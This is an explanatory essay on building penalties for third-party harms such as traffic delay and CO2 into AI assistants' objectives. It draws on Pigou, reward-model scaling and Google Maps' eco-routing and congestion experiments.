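# Pricing diffuse externalities inside an AI assistant's objective function

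## What it means to price a harm inside an assistant's objective

Pricing a harm inside an AI assistant's objective means scoring an action by its benefit to the user minus a penalty for the harm it does to other people. The question comes up for assistants that book, route or schedule things for someone. Suppose a driver asks for the fastest way home and the assistant finds a shortcut that saves her three minutes. Her car also slows two thousand other drivers on that road by six-tenths of a second each, which is too little for anyone to notice but adds up to twenty minutes.

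An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A harmful externality is diffuse when it spreads so thinly over many people that no single victim notices one action's share. Such harms can add up until everyone notices them. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways, according to *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024). Like conversational assistants, those route planners picked the best action for one user at a time.

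### Pigou's corrective charge

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging for such harm in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He described cases where person A, while doing a paid service for person B, harms other people who cannot make A compensate them. His examples include town smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and raised everyone's laundry bills, and motor cars that wore out the roads. A contract between A and B cannot fix the problem because neither of them bears the loss. Pigou proposed that the State tax the activity, and he cited the British petrol duty, which paid for roads, as a very partial attempt. An AI assistant fits his description closely, with the provider (the company that trains or deploys it) as A and the user as B, though this is an analogy, since Pigou had factories and landowners in mind. He never used the word "externality",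 as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, but his analysis captures the modern concept.

Marginal damage is the harm done by one more unit of an activity, such as one more car on the road or one more tonne of CO2. A Pigouvian price is a charge equal to the marginal damage at the best overall level of activity. One more car on a jammed road might delay other drivers by twenty minutes in total, while the same car on a road with a sensible amount of traffic might delay them by eight. The toll that keeps traffic at the sensible level is the value of eight minutes. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of heavy reliance on AI, applies the same rule, setting the corrective tax at the sum of three marginal external costs at the planner's optimum rather than at the level of use people would choose for themselves. An assistant that is alone in accounting for its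 harm is like a driver on the jammed road, whose car adds twenty minutes of delay. That delay falls to eight minutes only once enough drivers respond to the charge.

Some harms are subject to a limit even though nobody has estimated the damage they do. The shadow price of a limit is the value of relaxing it by one unit, and it can be used where no market price exists. If a city allows a thousand delivery trips a day through its centre, and the most valuable trip it turns away would have been worth 12 dollars, then the shadow price of a slot is 12 dollars. Calculating this price doesn't require an estimate of the harm a van does to residents, although whoever chose the limit presumably considered that harm.

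Marginal damage is often hard to estimate, and Faivre and Cen treat this as one of the main objections to corrective taxes. A tax that is too low discourages the harmful activity too little, and one that is too high suppresses worthwhile activity. Anyone who sets a price inside an assistant can make the same two errors.

### The objective with a penalty term

Written out, the assistant chooses the action *a* that achieves

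$$\max_a \; B(a) - \sum_k p_k \, h_k(a)$$

Here *B(a)* is the action's benefit to the user in dollars, and *k* labels the kinds of harm, such as delay to other drivers or CO2. The quantity *h_k(a)* is how much harm of kind *k* the action adds, in that harm's own unit (minutes, kilograms). It can be an expected value when the amount is uncertain. The internal price *p_k* is the number of dollars the assistant subtracts for each unit of that harm. Everything after the minus sign is the penalty term.

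The driver's two routes illustrate this, using invented figures. The main road takes three minutes longer than the shortcut, and she values her time at 30 cents a minute, so the main road is worth 90 cents less to her. It also covers slightly more distance, so the car burns more fuel.

| | Shortcut | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user, *B(a)* (dollars) | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| Delay to other drivers (minutes) | 20 | 5 |
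| CO2 (kilograms) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score with both prices at zero (dollars) | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| Score with delay at 30 cents a minute and CO2 at 20 cents a kilogram (dollars) | 3.60 | 7.10 |

With no penalty, the assistant picks the shortcut. It picks the main road when other people's time is priced like the driver's own and CO2 is priced at 200 dollars a tonne. The choice isn't very sensitive to the exact prices. With the carbon price fixed, the assistant picks the main road at any delay price above about 7 cents a minute, so valuing a stranger's minute at 20 cents or 40 gives the same route. The carbon price matters even less, since it would have to pass 7,000 dollars a tonne before the assistant switched back to the shortcut. Precision in *p* matters only for choices near a switching point, though a provider with millions of users will have many of those.

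Unlike a tax, a penalty term collects no money. A taxed driver decides for herself whether the shortcut is worth the toll, and the government can spend the revenue on the people who are delayed. With a penalty term, the assistant makes that decision for her. If it rejects the shortcut, her trip takes longer, and the other drivers get a faster road but no compensation for any remaining delay. The driver may not know the assistant made this choice unless it tells her.

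Measuring *h* needs as much care as choosing *p*. Google Maps introduced a default mode that suggests routes to minimise a driver's own CO2. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* contrasts this with routing that minimises the emissions of the whole system. When many drivers follow their own lowest-emission routes, congestion shifts, and congested traffic emits more per mile. If *h* includes only the guided car's emissions, it omits the emissions that car causes in other vehicles by adding to congestion, and changing *p* will not correct the omission.

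There is also some dispute about which losses to count. When an assistant books the cheaper of two hotels, the more expensive one loses a customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a rival's lost revenue in its broad "externality of action", which covers everyone who is affected by an agent's order but was not party to the delegation. Pigou argued against counting such losses, because customers gain what established producers lose through lower prices. His narrower list seems clearly better for a penalty term, because an assistant penalized for rivals' lost business would end up favoring expensive hotels over its own users' interests.

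### Where the penalty can sit in a real system

A penalty of this kind can be an explicit term in an optimiser's objective, a tendency learned from a reward model, or a written instruction to weigh harm to others. Only the explicit term has a number that people can read directly.

A route planner is the simplest case of an explicit cost. It gives each stretch of road a cost, usually travel time, and looks for the path with the smallest total, so a charge for delaying other people can be added to the cost of each stretch. The Register (2016) reported research on such "socially aware" routing that found overall congestion could fall by as much as 30 per cent if even a handful of motorists accepted slightly less convenient routes. Google Research has since tried rerouting a small share of real trips in ten US cities.

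The number can also be in the reward that trains an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the agent's own reward by one "caring coefficient" and adds the expected future returns of others, multiplied by a second. The agent ignores everyone else when the coefficients are 1 and 0, and ignores its own reward when the first is 0. Leaving aside the discount for future rewards, the second coefficient divided by the first works as a price on other people's welfare. In small simulated grid worlds, behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless as the coefficients changed. One variant is most similar to the penalty term above because it counts only reductions in others' prospects relative to the starting state and gives no credit for improvements.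 We can read the number in the reward, but the trained agent may follow it only approximately.

*Be Considerate* also helps distinguish pricing harm from penalising side effects, an approach in AI safety that discourages an agent from changing things it was not asked to change. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues' earlier observation that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A price on harm to others applies to the externality directly, so setting it requires some account of who gets hurt and by how much.

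Conversational assistants mostly lack an explicit term of this kind. Part of their training can use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgments of sample answers how to score new ones. If those people prefer travel plans that spare the neighbours, the assistant will drift towards such plans, although nobody has written down a price for the harm. An outsider can only offer the assistant choices and infer an implicit price, the price per unit of harm that would explain what it picks. For instance, if an assistant valued the driver's time and the carbon at the table's rates and still took the shortcut, it would be acting as if a minute of other people's time were worth less than 7 cents.

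Written instructions are no more exact. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its assistant Claude should behave, lists probability, severity and breadth among the factors Claude should weigh when considering harm to third parties, but gives them no numerical weights. It also blurs the line between written instructions and learned tendencies, because the text is used in training. Anthropic writes on the document's web page that the content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour may not always match it. An instruction of this sort can make an assistant take strangers into account, but it can't settle whether three minutes of the user's time outweigh fifteen minutes of theirs.

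### Direct and social alignment

Much work on AI alignment asks whether a system pursues the goals people want it to, without always specifying which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. The operator is whoever creates and controls the system; for a personal assistant, the nearest equivalent is the user, followed by the provider. A system is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example is a developer called Mark, whose recommendation system raises engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and changes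 nothing, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

Making an assistant better at serving its user therefore does not remove the externality, and might make it worse. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues similarly from welfare economics that even agents that optimise correctly can affect others through unpriced channels, for which a corrective price is a standard remedy. Korinek and Balwit want the assistant to strike the balance of benefit and harm that society would choose, not to drive every externality to zero. The formula strikes that balance if its prices are right. But adding up dollars already involves a judgement about what "right" means, because it counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. Korinek and Balwit describe this kind of welfare function as maximising economic efficiency without regard to distribution.

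Society could put the norm on the people who run an assistant instead of in the assistant itself. Korinek and Balwit think that rules for operators are enough if operators comply with them and their systems do exactly what they intend. Where either condition fails, they favour norms that apply to the AI system itself, and they expect this to matter more as systems take over more decisions. Harm can also be hard to trace to one actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that orders supplies, where a bad order has several joint causes, including the vendor's page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it and the agent's authority to buy. A tax or a lawsuit requires identifying someone to charge. A penalty term avoids this because it applies before the act, but it requires a forecast of *h(a)*, and errors in that forecast are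 repeated. Where a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, an agent keeps making them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

The case against is mostly about authority. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who acts on a mistaken picture of society's preferences becomes a dictator, and a provider that writes one price into millions of assistants runs that risk. There is also no complete set of social preferences to consult, because Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. For prices, this probably means a range instead of a single number. Most people might agree that a stranger's minute is worth between 10 and 50 cents, but on nothing narrower. That range would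 be enough to choose between the driver's two routes, because all of it lies above 7 cents.

### Rival answers on the size of the price

Suppose a flight emits one tonne of CO2, which does 200 dollars of damage, and the ticket already includes a carbon tax of 60 dollars. One option is to set *p* at the full marginal damage, 200 dollars. For carbon dioxide, this is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all future damage from one more tonne. A second is to copy the public price, the tax, toll or permit price that the user already pays for the same harm, here 60 dollars, on the grounds that a government has the standing to set such a figure and a software company does not. A third is to use the residual price, the part of the external cost that remains after public prices have been paid. This is 140 dollars, because the fare has already reduced *B(a)* by the other 60. A fourth is for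 the provider to skip the damage estimate, set a harm budget (a cap on the total harm that all its assistants may cause in a period) and choose whatever *p* keeps them within it, which might be 20 dollars in a quiet month and 300 in a busy one. The last option is to set *p* at zero, on the view that externalities are a matter for law and markets, as Pigou supposed when he assigned the remedy to the State, and that an assistant should simply do its best for its user within the rules. The residual price is also zero wherever the tax equals the damage, so the disagreement between these two options is largely about how often governments set the tax at that level.

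## Comparing minutes, money and emissions when a slower route burns less fuel

An assistant can subtract the cost of emissions, priced per tonne, only from a benefit that is also measured in dollars, and most of what it does for its user is not. Google Maps handles a simple version of this problem when it compares the fastest route with a slower one that burns less fuel. The slower route adds minutes to the driver's trip, saves her some money on fuel and emits a little less CO2, which benefits everyone else.

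The fastest route is often also the cheapest and cleanest. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that ordinary navigation cut users' travel time by 6.5% and their CO2 emissions by 1.7%. Fuel-efficient routing, a separate feature, matters on trips where the fastest route is not the cleanest.

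### How Google Maps picks a fuel-efficient route

Before the launch, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, NREL (2021), announced that Google Maps would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when it had approximately the same arrival time as the fastest one. When the greener route could take longer, the app would show drivers the difference in CO2 and let them choose. Google's current help page describes much the same rule in terms of fuel or energy, and drivers can switch the preference off. Neither description defines "approximately the same" in minutes. A picture in Google's *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* shows a 14-minute eco-friendly route beside a 12-minute alternative, so two minutes may fall within the tolerance, though a promotional picture is weak evidence.

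The rule needs a fuel forecast for each route, and NREL supplied two tools for this. FASTSim simulates a vehicle's powertrain. RouteE predicts energy use on each stretch of road from expected congestion, speed, road type, number of lanes, gradient and turns. Its ready-made models draw on a million miles of recorded driving, according to the *RouteE* page from NLR, as NREL is now called. Google's *Navigate more sustainably and optimize for fuel savings with eco-friendly routing* explains that the estimate uses regionally representative vehicles for each engine type rather than the driver's own car, so a small petrol hatchback and a large petrol pickup get the same estimate.

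*Evaluating Google Maps' Eco-Routes* (Jovanovic, Gavric and Stevanovic, 2024) compared Google's picks with a detailed traffic simulation of the University of Pittsburgh campus. The two favoured the same route in 10 of 29 cases and different routes in 11. In the other 8, Google recommended no eco-route. The trips were short, with little difference in fuel use between routes, and the simulation relied on an emissions model built from old vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about longer drives. But it suggests that on short trips Google's fuel forecast may not even rank the routes correctly.

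Google estimates that the feature avoided more than 3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025. It subtracts the fuel used on the fuel-efficient routes that drivers chose from the fuel they would have burned on the fastest routes, which it has to predict because nobody observes the trips that drivers didn't take. It then adjusts for the mix of vehicles, the emissions from producing fuel and mismatches between assumed and actual engines. The listed adjustments don't cover effects on other traffic, although *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that several services raised Rome's total CO2 once adoption passed certain rates.

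The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 central estimate of the social cost of carbon is 190 dollars a tonne, so 3 million tonnes are worth 570 million dollars. Google's method counts fuel but not minutes, so it can't show whether the time drivers gave up was worth more than the fuel and carbon they saved. Google estimates that 45 million users in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and avoided about 4,000 tonnes. That is about 89 grams per user for the month, worth 1.7 cents.

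### Turning the trade into dollars

The slower route is the better choice when

$$c\,\Delta f + p\,e\,\Delta f > v\,\Delta t$$

Here *Δt* is the extra time, *v* is the driver's value of time, *Δf* is the fuel saved in litres, *c* is the pump price per litre, *e* is the CO2 from burning a litre, and *p* is the internal price of CO2. The first term is a private gain, which belongs in *B(a)*, because the driver would want the assistant to count it even if *p* were zero. Only the second term measures the benefit to other people. An assistant that plans trips through Google's routing service can request estimated fuel consumption in microlitres, as Google's *Get an eco-friendly route* explains.

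At 190 dollars a tonne, a kilogram of CO2 costs 19 cents. For a driver who values her time at 20 dollars an hour, a second is worth 0.56 cents, so avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth about 34 seconds of her time.

Suppose a driver is travelling 30 km in a car that burns 7 litres per 100 km, and a slower route would use 10% less fuel. The slower route saves 0.21 litres, which avoids about 0.48 kg of CO2 at 2.3 kg a litre. *DriveStats* (2024), a study of driving displays, used the national average petrol price at the time, which was $3.85 a US gallon. At that price, the fuel saving is worth 21.4 cents. The CO2 saving is worth another 9.2 cents. Together they justify a delay of 55 seconds, of which the carbon accounts for only 17.

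If the assistant accepts a two-minute delay for the same saving, the time costs her 66.7 cents, and she is still 45.3 cents worse off after the fuel money. The trade breaks even only if 0.48 kg of CO2 is worth 45.3 cents, or about 940 dollars a tonne. Leaving out the fuel money would raise that price to about 1,380 dollars, while a car that burns 9.4 litres per 100 km would lower it to about 580. Ignoring the two minutes because she won't notice them is the same mistake as ignoring a harm because no single victim notices it.

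The implied price also depends on the driver. The table applies the same two-minute rule to three people in identical cars.

| Value of time (dollars an hour) | Cost of two minutes (cents) | Cost after fuel savings (cents) | Implied carbon price (dollars a tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 11.9 | about 250 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 45.3 | about 940 |
| 40 | 133.3 | 111.9 | about 2,300 |

If a user's time is worth less than about 6.40 dollars an hour, the fuel savings alone make up for the delay, and the rule implies no carbon price. A provider can ask everyone to accept the same delay or apply the same carbon price to everyone, but it can't do both unless it assumes that everyone's time is worth the same.

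A planner can apply the price while it searches for routes or only when it ranks a shortlist. *Energy-Aware Route Planning with RouteE Compass* (Reinicke, Fitzgerald et al., 2025) compared the two on sample trips. Ranking a shortlist missed many of the best compromises between time and energy, even after 200 rounds of generating candidates, while including energy in the search produced a smooth range of them. The study also ran 25 million US trips with different weights on energy and found that every type of vehicle tested could save some energy for a small loss of time. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) varies the weight of travel time against carbon cost in six US cities. In both studies, the weight is something a provider could publish, unlike a tolerance for "approximately the same" arrival time.

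### Estimating the value of an hour

Researchers estimate the value of time from choices between faster, more expensive trips and slower, cheaper ones. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) adapted an earlier survey that asked drivers to rank 13 versions of a trip, which differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. In the updated version, one trip takes 40 minutes and is free, while two others take 10 minutes and cost 9 and 15 dollars. Someone who ranks the 9-dollar trip above the free one is willing to pay at least 18 dollars per hour saved. If she also ranks the 15-dollar trip below the free one, she is willing to pay less than 30 dollars per hour. A statistical model fitted to many such rankings estimates how much each minute and each dollar lowers a trip's appeal. Dividing the first number by the second gives the value of time.

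Yan and colleagues note that people's estimated value of time rises when the survey offers them more expensive trade-offs. It also varies with income and the purpose of the trip. An assistant that doesn't know how a user values her time could guess from her circumstances, but its guesses may vary too little from user to user. When Yan and colleagues gave the survey to OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, and assigned it different incomes and trip purposes, its overall value of time was close to people's but varied less with income. An assistant with that bias would overvalue the time of poorer users or undervalue that of richer ones.

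### Giving a reward score a unit

Minutes at least have a market in toll lanes and express trains. The score that a reward model gives to a language model's answer has no natural unit. Developers usually fit it to pairwise judgments with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where *r₁* and *r₂* are the scores. A gap of one point means that people choose the first answer about 73% of the time. The gap reflects how reliably people choose an answer, which is different from how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two corrections, one to a spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so the model treats the improvements as equally large.

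To subtract a dollar penalty from such a score, a developer needs an exchange rate *λ*, in points per dollar:

$$r(a) - \lambda \sum_k p_k\, h_k(a)$$

An error in *λ* has the same effect as an error in every price at once. If a point is really worth ten dollars and the developer assumes it is worth one, the assistant will treat carbon priced at 190 dollars a tonne as though it cost 1,900.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay to get the better of two answers, for more than 25,000 pairs, and fitted the reward so that the gap between two scores matched the stated amount. On pairs held back for testing, its squared error was 56% smaller than that of a reward fitted to preferences alone. In principle this puts the score in dollars and makes *λ* equal to one. But the raters never actually paid, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much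 money she has. Whitfill and Slocum also allow for dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, to make raters comparable. This suits their purpose, which is choosing between models, but the score is then no longer in dollars. A provider that keeps the raw amounts gives more influence to raters who can afford to name large ones.

A developer could instead ask how many minutes people would wait for the better answer. Everyone has the same 24 hours in a day, so the replies depend less on wealth, although a minute before a train leaves is worth more than a minute on a Sunday afternoon. The developer still has to convert minutes to dollars to add the emissions penalty, because the damage estimates are in dollars. The damage from a kilogram of CO2 equals the value of 34 seconds at 20 dollars an hour, but only 11 seconds at 60 dollars an hour. If the developer used each user's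 own hourly rate, a rich user's emissions would therefore count for less.

**Normalising by range** rescales each criterion from 0 for the worst option available to 1 for the best, then applies weights. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and 2.1 litres and a greener one takes 22 minutes and 1.89 litres, with 60% of the weight on time. The fast route wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a third route that takes 40 minutes and 2.0 litres shrinks the greener route's delay to a tenth of the range, so the greener route now wins by 0.94 to 0.6. Nobody would take the third route, yet including it raises the implied value of a litre, measured in minutes, tenfold. A fixed range avoids this, but whoever chooses the range is indirectly choosing a price. The weights also need a justification, and Jovanovic and colleagues, who used a related method to rank routes by fuel and pollution, based theirs on their own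 perception.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, a model writes several answers to one prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when developers add several rewards together, the one that varies most dominates. In one experiment, a small model trained to translate English into readable Japanese avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese altogether. *MO-GRPO* divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when rewards are correlated and have large scales.

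Normalising each reward separately would stop a carbon price from controlling the weight of the penalty. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change how their method ranks answers. They count this as an advantage because developers needn't tune the scales by hand. But an internal price is such a constant, so raising it from 190 to 1,900 dollars a tonne would change nothing if carbon were a separate reward. A prompt whose answers differ by ten grams of CO2 would also have as much influence as one whose answers differ by a tonne. If benefit and harm are already in dollars, it seems better to subtract harm from benefit and then normalise the result, even though the model may then learn slowly from small penalties.

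A developer can also apply a weight after normalising, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does. The weight is then an amount per standard deviation, not per tonne, and changing it may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers short. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 moved the share of overlong answers on one hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being a much easier goal than correctness. The weights worked more predictably once the model earned the length reward only for correct answers. By analogy, a provider might halve its carbon price and see no change in behaviour, so it would have to estimate the trained model's implicit price from the model's choices.

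### Objections to a single scale

The training methods surveyed in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) combine objectives in a weighted sum, and the weights are exchange rates. They do this even though the paper describes balancing "incommensurable objectives" as the default setting for general-purpose language models. Some people reject such comparisons altogether, because willingness to pay rises with income and because goods such as health or an unspoiled landscape don't seem to have a dollar value.

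The usual reply is that any consistent way of choosing implies a rate, whether or not anyone writes it down. If an assistant takes the greener route in the example when it delays the 20-dollar driver by two minutes but refuses at four, it acts as though a tonne of CO2 were worth between 940 and 2,300 dollars. Choosing inconsistently wastes time. An assistant that accepts a delay of 34 seconds per kilogram of CO2 saved on one trip but refuses 10 seconds per kilogram on another could save the same CO2 with less delay by doing the reverse.

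This reply seems right, but an implied rate only describes behaviour. It doesn't show that the rate is justified, or that money is the reason for the choice. A rule that forbids some harm whatever the benefit has no finite rate, and someone who finds two options hard to compare may accept a range of rates instead of one.

The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about income. If the assistant priced carbon at 300 dollars a tonne and used each driver's own value of time, it would send the 10-dollar driver in the table on the slow route and let the 40-dollar driver take the fast one. That cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars, but it does so by slowing down the people who are paid least for their time. A provider could give poorer people's losses extra weight, as Germany's official climate damage figures do, or use one value of time for everybody. A single value will misjudge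 what some drivers would choose, but because they can switch the default off, that is probably a smaller fault than routinely giving lower-paid drivers the slower route.

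## Pricing congestion in Google Maps' ten-city experiment

The delay a car causes depends on the traffic around it, whereas a kilogram of CO2 does the same damage whichever car emits it. A driver on an empty street at night delays nobody, but at rush hour she can delay strangers by far more time than she loses to the jam herself. An assistant can value a stranger's minute about the same as its user's, so most of the difficulty is in estimating *h*, the number of minutes each route adds to other people's trips. Google Research tried a rough version of congestion pricing on real traffic by making Google Maps penalize certain busy roads in ten US cities more than usual when choosing routes.

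### The delay one more car causes

If a road takes *l(x)* minutes when *x* cars are on it, those cars spend *x l(x)* minutes there in total. One more car increases the total by

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,l(x)\big] = l(x) + x\,l'(x)$$

The term *l(x)* is the new driver's own travel time, and *x l′(x)* is the delay to everyone else, because each of the other *x* cars slows down by *l′(x)*. In the shortcut example, *x* was 2,000 cars and *l′(x)* was six-tenths of a second, so the total delay to others was 20 minutes. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver *x l′(x)*, calculated at the traffic levels that minimize total travel time, so it is a Pigouvian price measured in minutes. If every road carries its toll, drivers who each choose their own cheapest route settle into those traffic levels, as Paul, Williams and colleagues explain in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026).

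Selfish routing, in which each driver takes whichever route is fastest for her, can fall well short of that. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, illustrate the problem with a two-road network named after Pigou. Suppose a ring road always takes an hour, while a tunnel takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The tunnel never takes more than an hour, so nobody has a reason to choose the ring road. Everyone drives through the tunnel, and every trip takes an hour. The average trip, in hours, is

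$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1$$

The average travel time is lowest at *x* = 1/2, when tunnel drivers take half an hour and ring-road drivers take an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. When drivers choose selfishly, the average is one hour, or 4/3 of the lowest average. Researchers call this ratio the price of anarchy.

In the tunnel, *l(x)* = *x* and *l′(x)* = 1, so the toll at the best level of traffic is half an hour. Drivers then compare *x* + 1/2 for the tunnel with 1 for the ring road, and these are equal when half of them use the tunnel. If a government collects the toll in money, tunnel drivers pay what their saved half hour is worth, and nobody gains until the government spends the revenue. An assistant that adds the half hour only to its own calculation lets the tunnel drivers keep the saved time. But it has to send half its users on a trip that takes twice as long, and any of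 them could save nearly 30 minutes by ignoring its advice.

The charge doesn't have to be exact. If the assistant undercounts or overcounts the delay to other drivers but keeps updating the charge as traffic changes, the tunnel's share settles at 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the weight the assistant gives that delay.

| Weight on others' delay, *w* | Share using the tunnel | Average trip (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
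|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 50.4 | 64% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 46.7 | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 45 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 | 89% |
| 4 | 20% | 50.4 | 64% |

A provider that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still gets 89% of the benefit. Çolak, Lima and González found something similar in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. When they modelled central routing with different weights on the social good, moderate weights were enough to save significant time.

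A fixed charge is riskier than one that adjusts to traffic. When drivers choose selfishly, the tunnel is full, and the marginal damage from one more car is an hour of delay in total. If the provider fixed the toll at that hour, the tunnel would never be worth taking, everyone would use the ring road, and the average trip would again take an hour. A fixed toll can also go wrong if the provider misjudges demand. In an example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, a planner expects a quarter of the actual traffic and sets the toll at a quarter of an hour. Three-quarters of the drivers then use the tunnel, and the average trip takes 48.75 minutes instead of 45. A navigation company can see current traffic, so it is better placed than most toll authorities to keep recalculating the toll.

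### How much time real roads waste

The price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 on a network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Real roads slow down more abruptly as they fill. Under the usual formula, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, and the worst-case ratio is about 2.15. Paul and colleagues calculated lower ratios for eight models of real networks, including Anaheim, Barcelona and Chicago. The ratios ranged from 1.014 to 1.094 at normal demand and rose to at most 1.20 when they changed the demand. At normal demand, perfect tolls would cut total travel time by 1.4% to 8.6%.

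Larger figures usually don't measure savings on whole trips. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* reports that Çolak and colleagues' socially optimal routing reduced time losses by 15% to 30%, where time loss is only the time that congestion adds to a trip. If congestion accounts for 6 minutes of a 30-minute trip, cutting those 6 minutes by a fifth saves 1.2 minutes, or 4% of the trip. That is within the range of whole-trip savings on the eight networks.

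### What Google changed

Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, a July post that accompanied the *Nature Cities* paper *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each of ten major US cities, the team chose about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic and raised their "perceived cost" in Google Maps' algorithm, so that the app favored other routes with similar travel times and road types. Matching the road type presumably limited diversion onto residential streets.

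For six months, Google alternated daily between the modified algorithm and the normal one across each whole city. Rerouting random trips and comparing them with other trips on the same day, though simpler, would have hidden most of the benefit, because the other drivers would have had the same clearer roads. On treatment days, the modified algorithm changed the recommended route for under 2% of the trips Google observed.

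On the targeted segments, the median increase in speed across cities was about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. These gains could have come at the expense of the roads that took the diverted cars, so the team also measured every segment whose traffic changed as a result. Speeds on this larger set rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Google estimates that the change could save thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent per city per year. New York's congestion charge raised speeds in the charging zone by about 10%, according to draft results from Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues. A charge that drivers pay can discourage them from driving at all, whereas Google's change only rerouted them. Where such a charge exists, an assistant would only need to price the part of the externality that the charge doesn't cover.

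A gain of 0.35% is hard for any one driver to notice, because it saves only about two seconds for someone who spends ten minutes on affected roads. If 98 of every 100 drivers each save two seconds and the app reroutes the other two, each rerouted driver can lose a little over a minute and a half before the losses outweigh the gains. This calculation is rough, and Arora and Kreidieh don't give a separate travel time for rerouted drivers. But they describe the alternative routes as having similar travel times, so a net gain seems likely.

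The post does not give the size of the added cost, or explain whether the team derived it from the delay each car causes or just chose it. The design resembles a nudge more than a full set of marginal-cost tolls, because the team picked its road segments in advance from historical patterns, while such tolls would apply to every congested road and change with the traffic. So the experiment is good evidence that some positive price on congestion improves traffic, but it gives little guidance on what the price should be.

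A provider could derive the price from data it already has. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula with a fourth power, a road's travel time is

$$l(x) = t_0\left[1 + b\left(\frac{x}{c}\right)^4\right]$$

where *t₀* is the time on an empty road, *c* is the road's capacity and *b* is a constant. Differentiating and multiplying by *x* gives

$$x\,l'(x) = 4\,t_0\,b\left(\frac{x}{c}\right)^4 = 4\,\big[l(x) - t_0\big]$$

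One more car adds four times as much delay to everyone else's trips combined as its own driver suffers. If a segment takes 2 minutes when empty and 2.5 minutes now, the driver loses half a minute and adds 2 minutes to other people's trips, worth about 67 cents if their time is worth 20 dollars an hour. The Pigouvian price, set at the best level of traffic, is somewhat lower. The formula describes steady traffic, so it misses queues that spill back and block other junctions. The University of Minnesota eco-routing project ran into this problem, and its researchers proposed a heuristic because exact marginal costs were too hard to calculate in real time.

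### Steering only part of the traffic

Google guides only some cars, which affects both the size of the benefit and who gets it. Suppose a provider guides 10% of the drivers in the tunnel example and everyone else still takes the fastest route. The provider sends all its users to the ring road, which cuts the tunnel trip to 54 minutes and the average trip to 54.6. Diverting a tenth of the traffic achieves 36% of the possible saving. The first diversions help most because the tunnel is most crowded then, which may explain how Google could change city-wide speeds by altering so few trips.

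But all of the benefit goes to other people. The provider's users still take an hour, while drivers with a selfish app now take 54 minutes. If users find this out, some will probably switch apps. Arora and Kreidieh write that navigation users and non-users both gain from the clearer roads. This is true on average if most users keep their old routes, but not for a user whom the app sends on a longer route.

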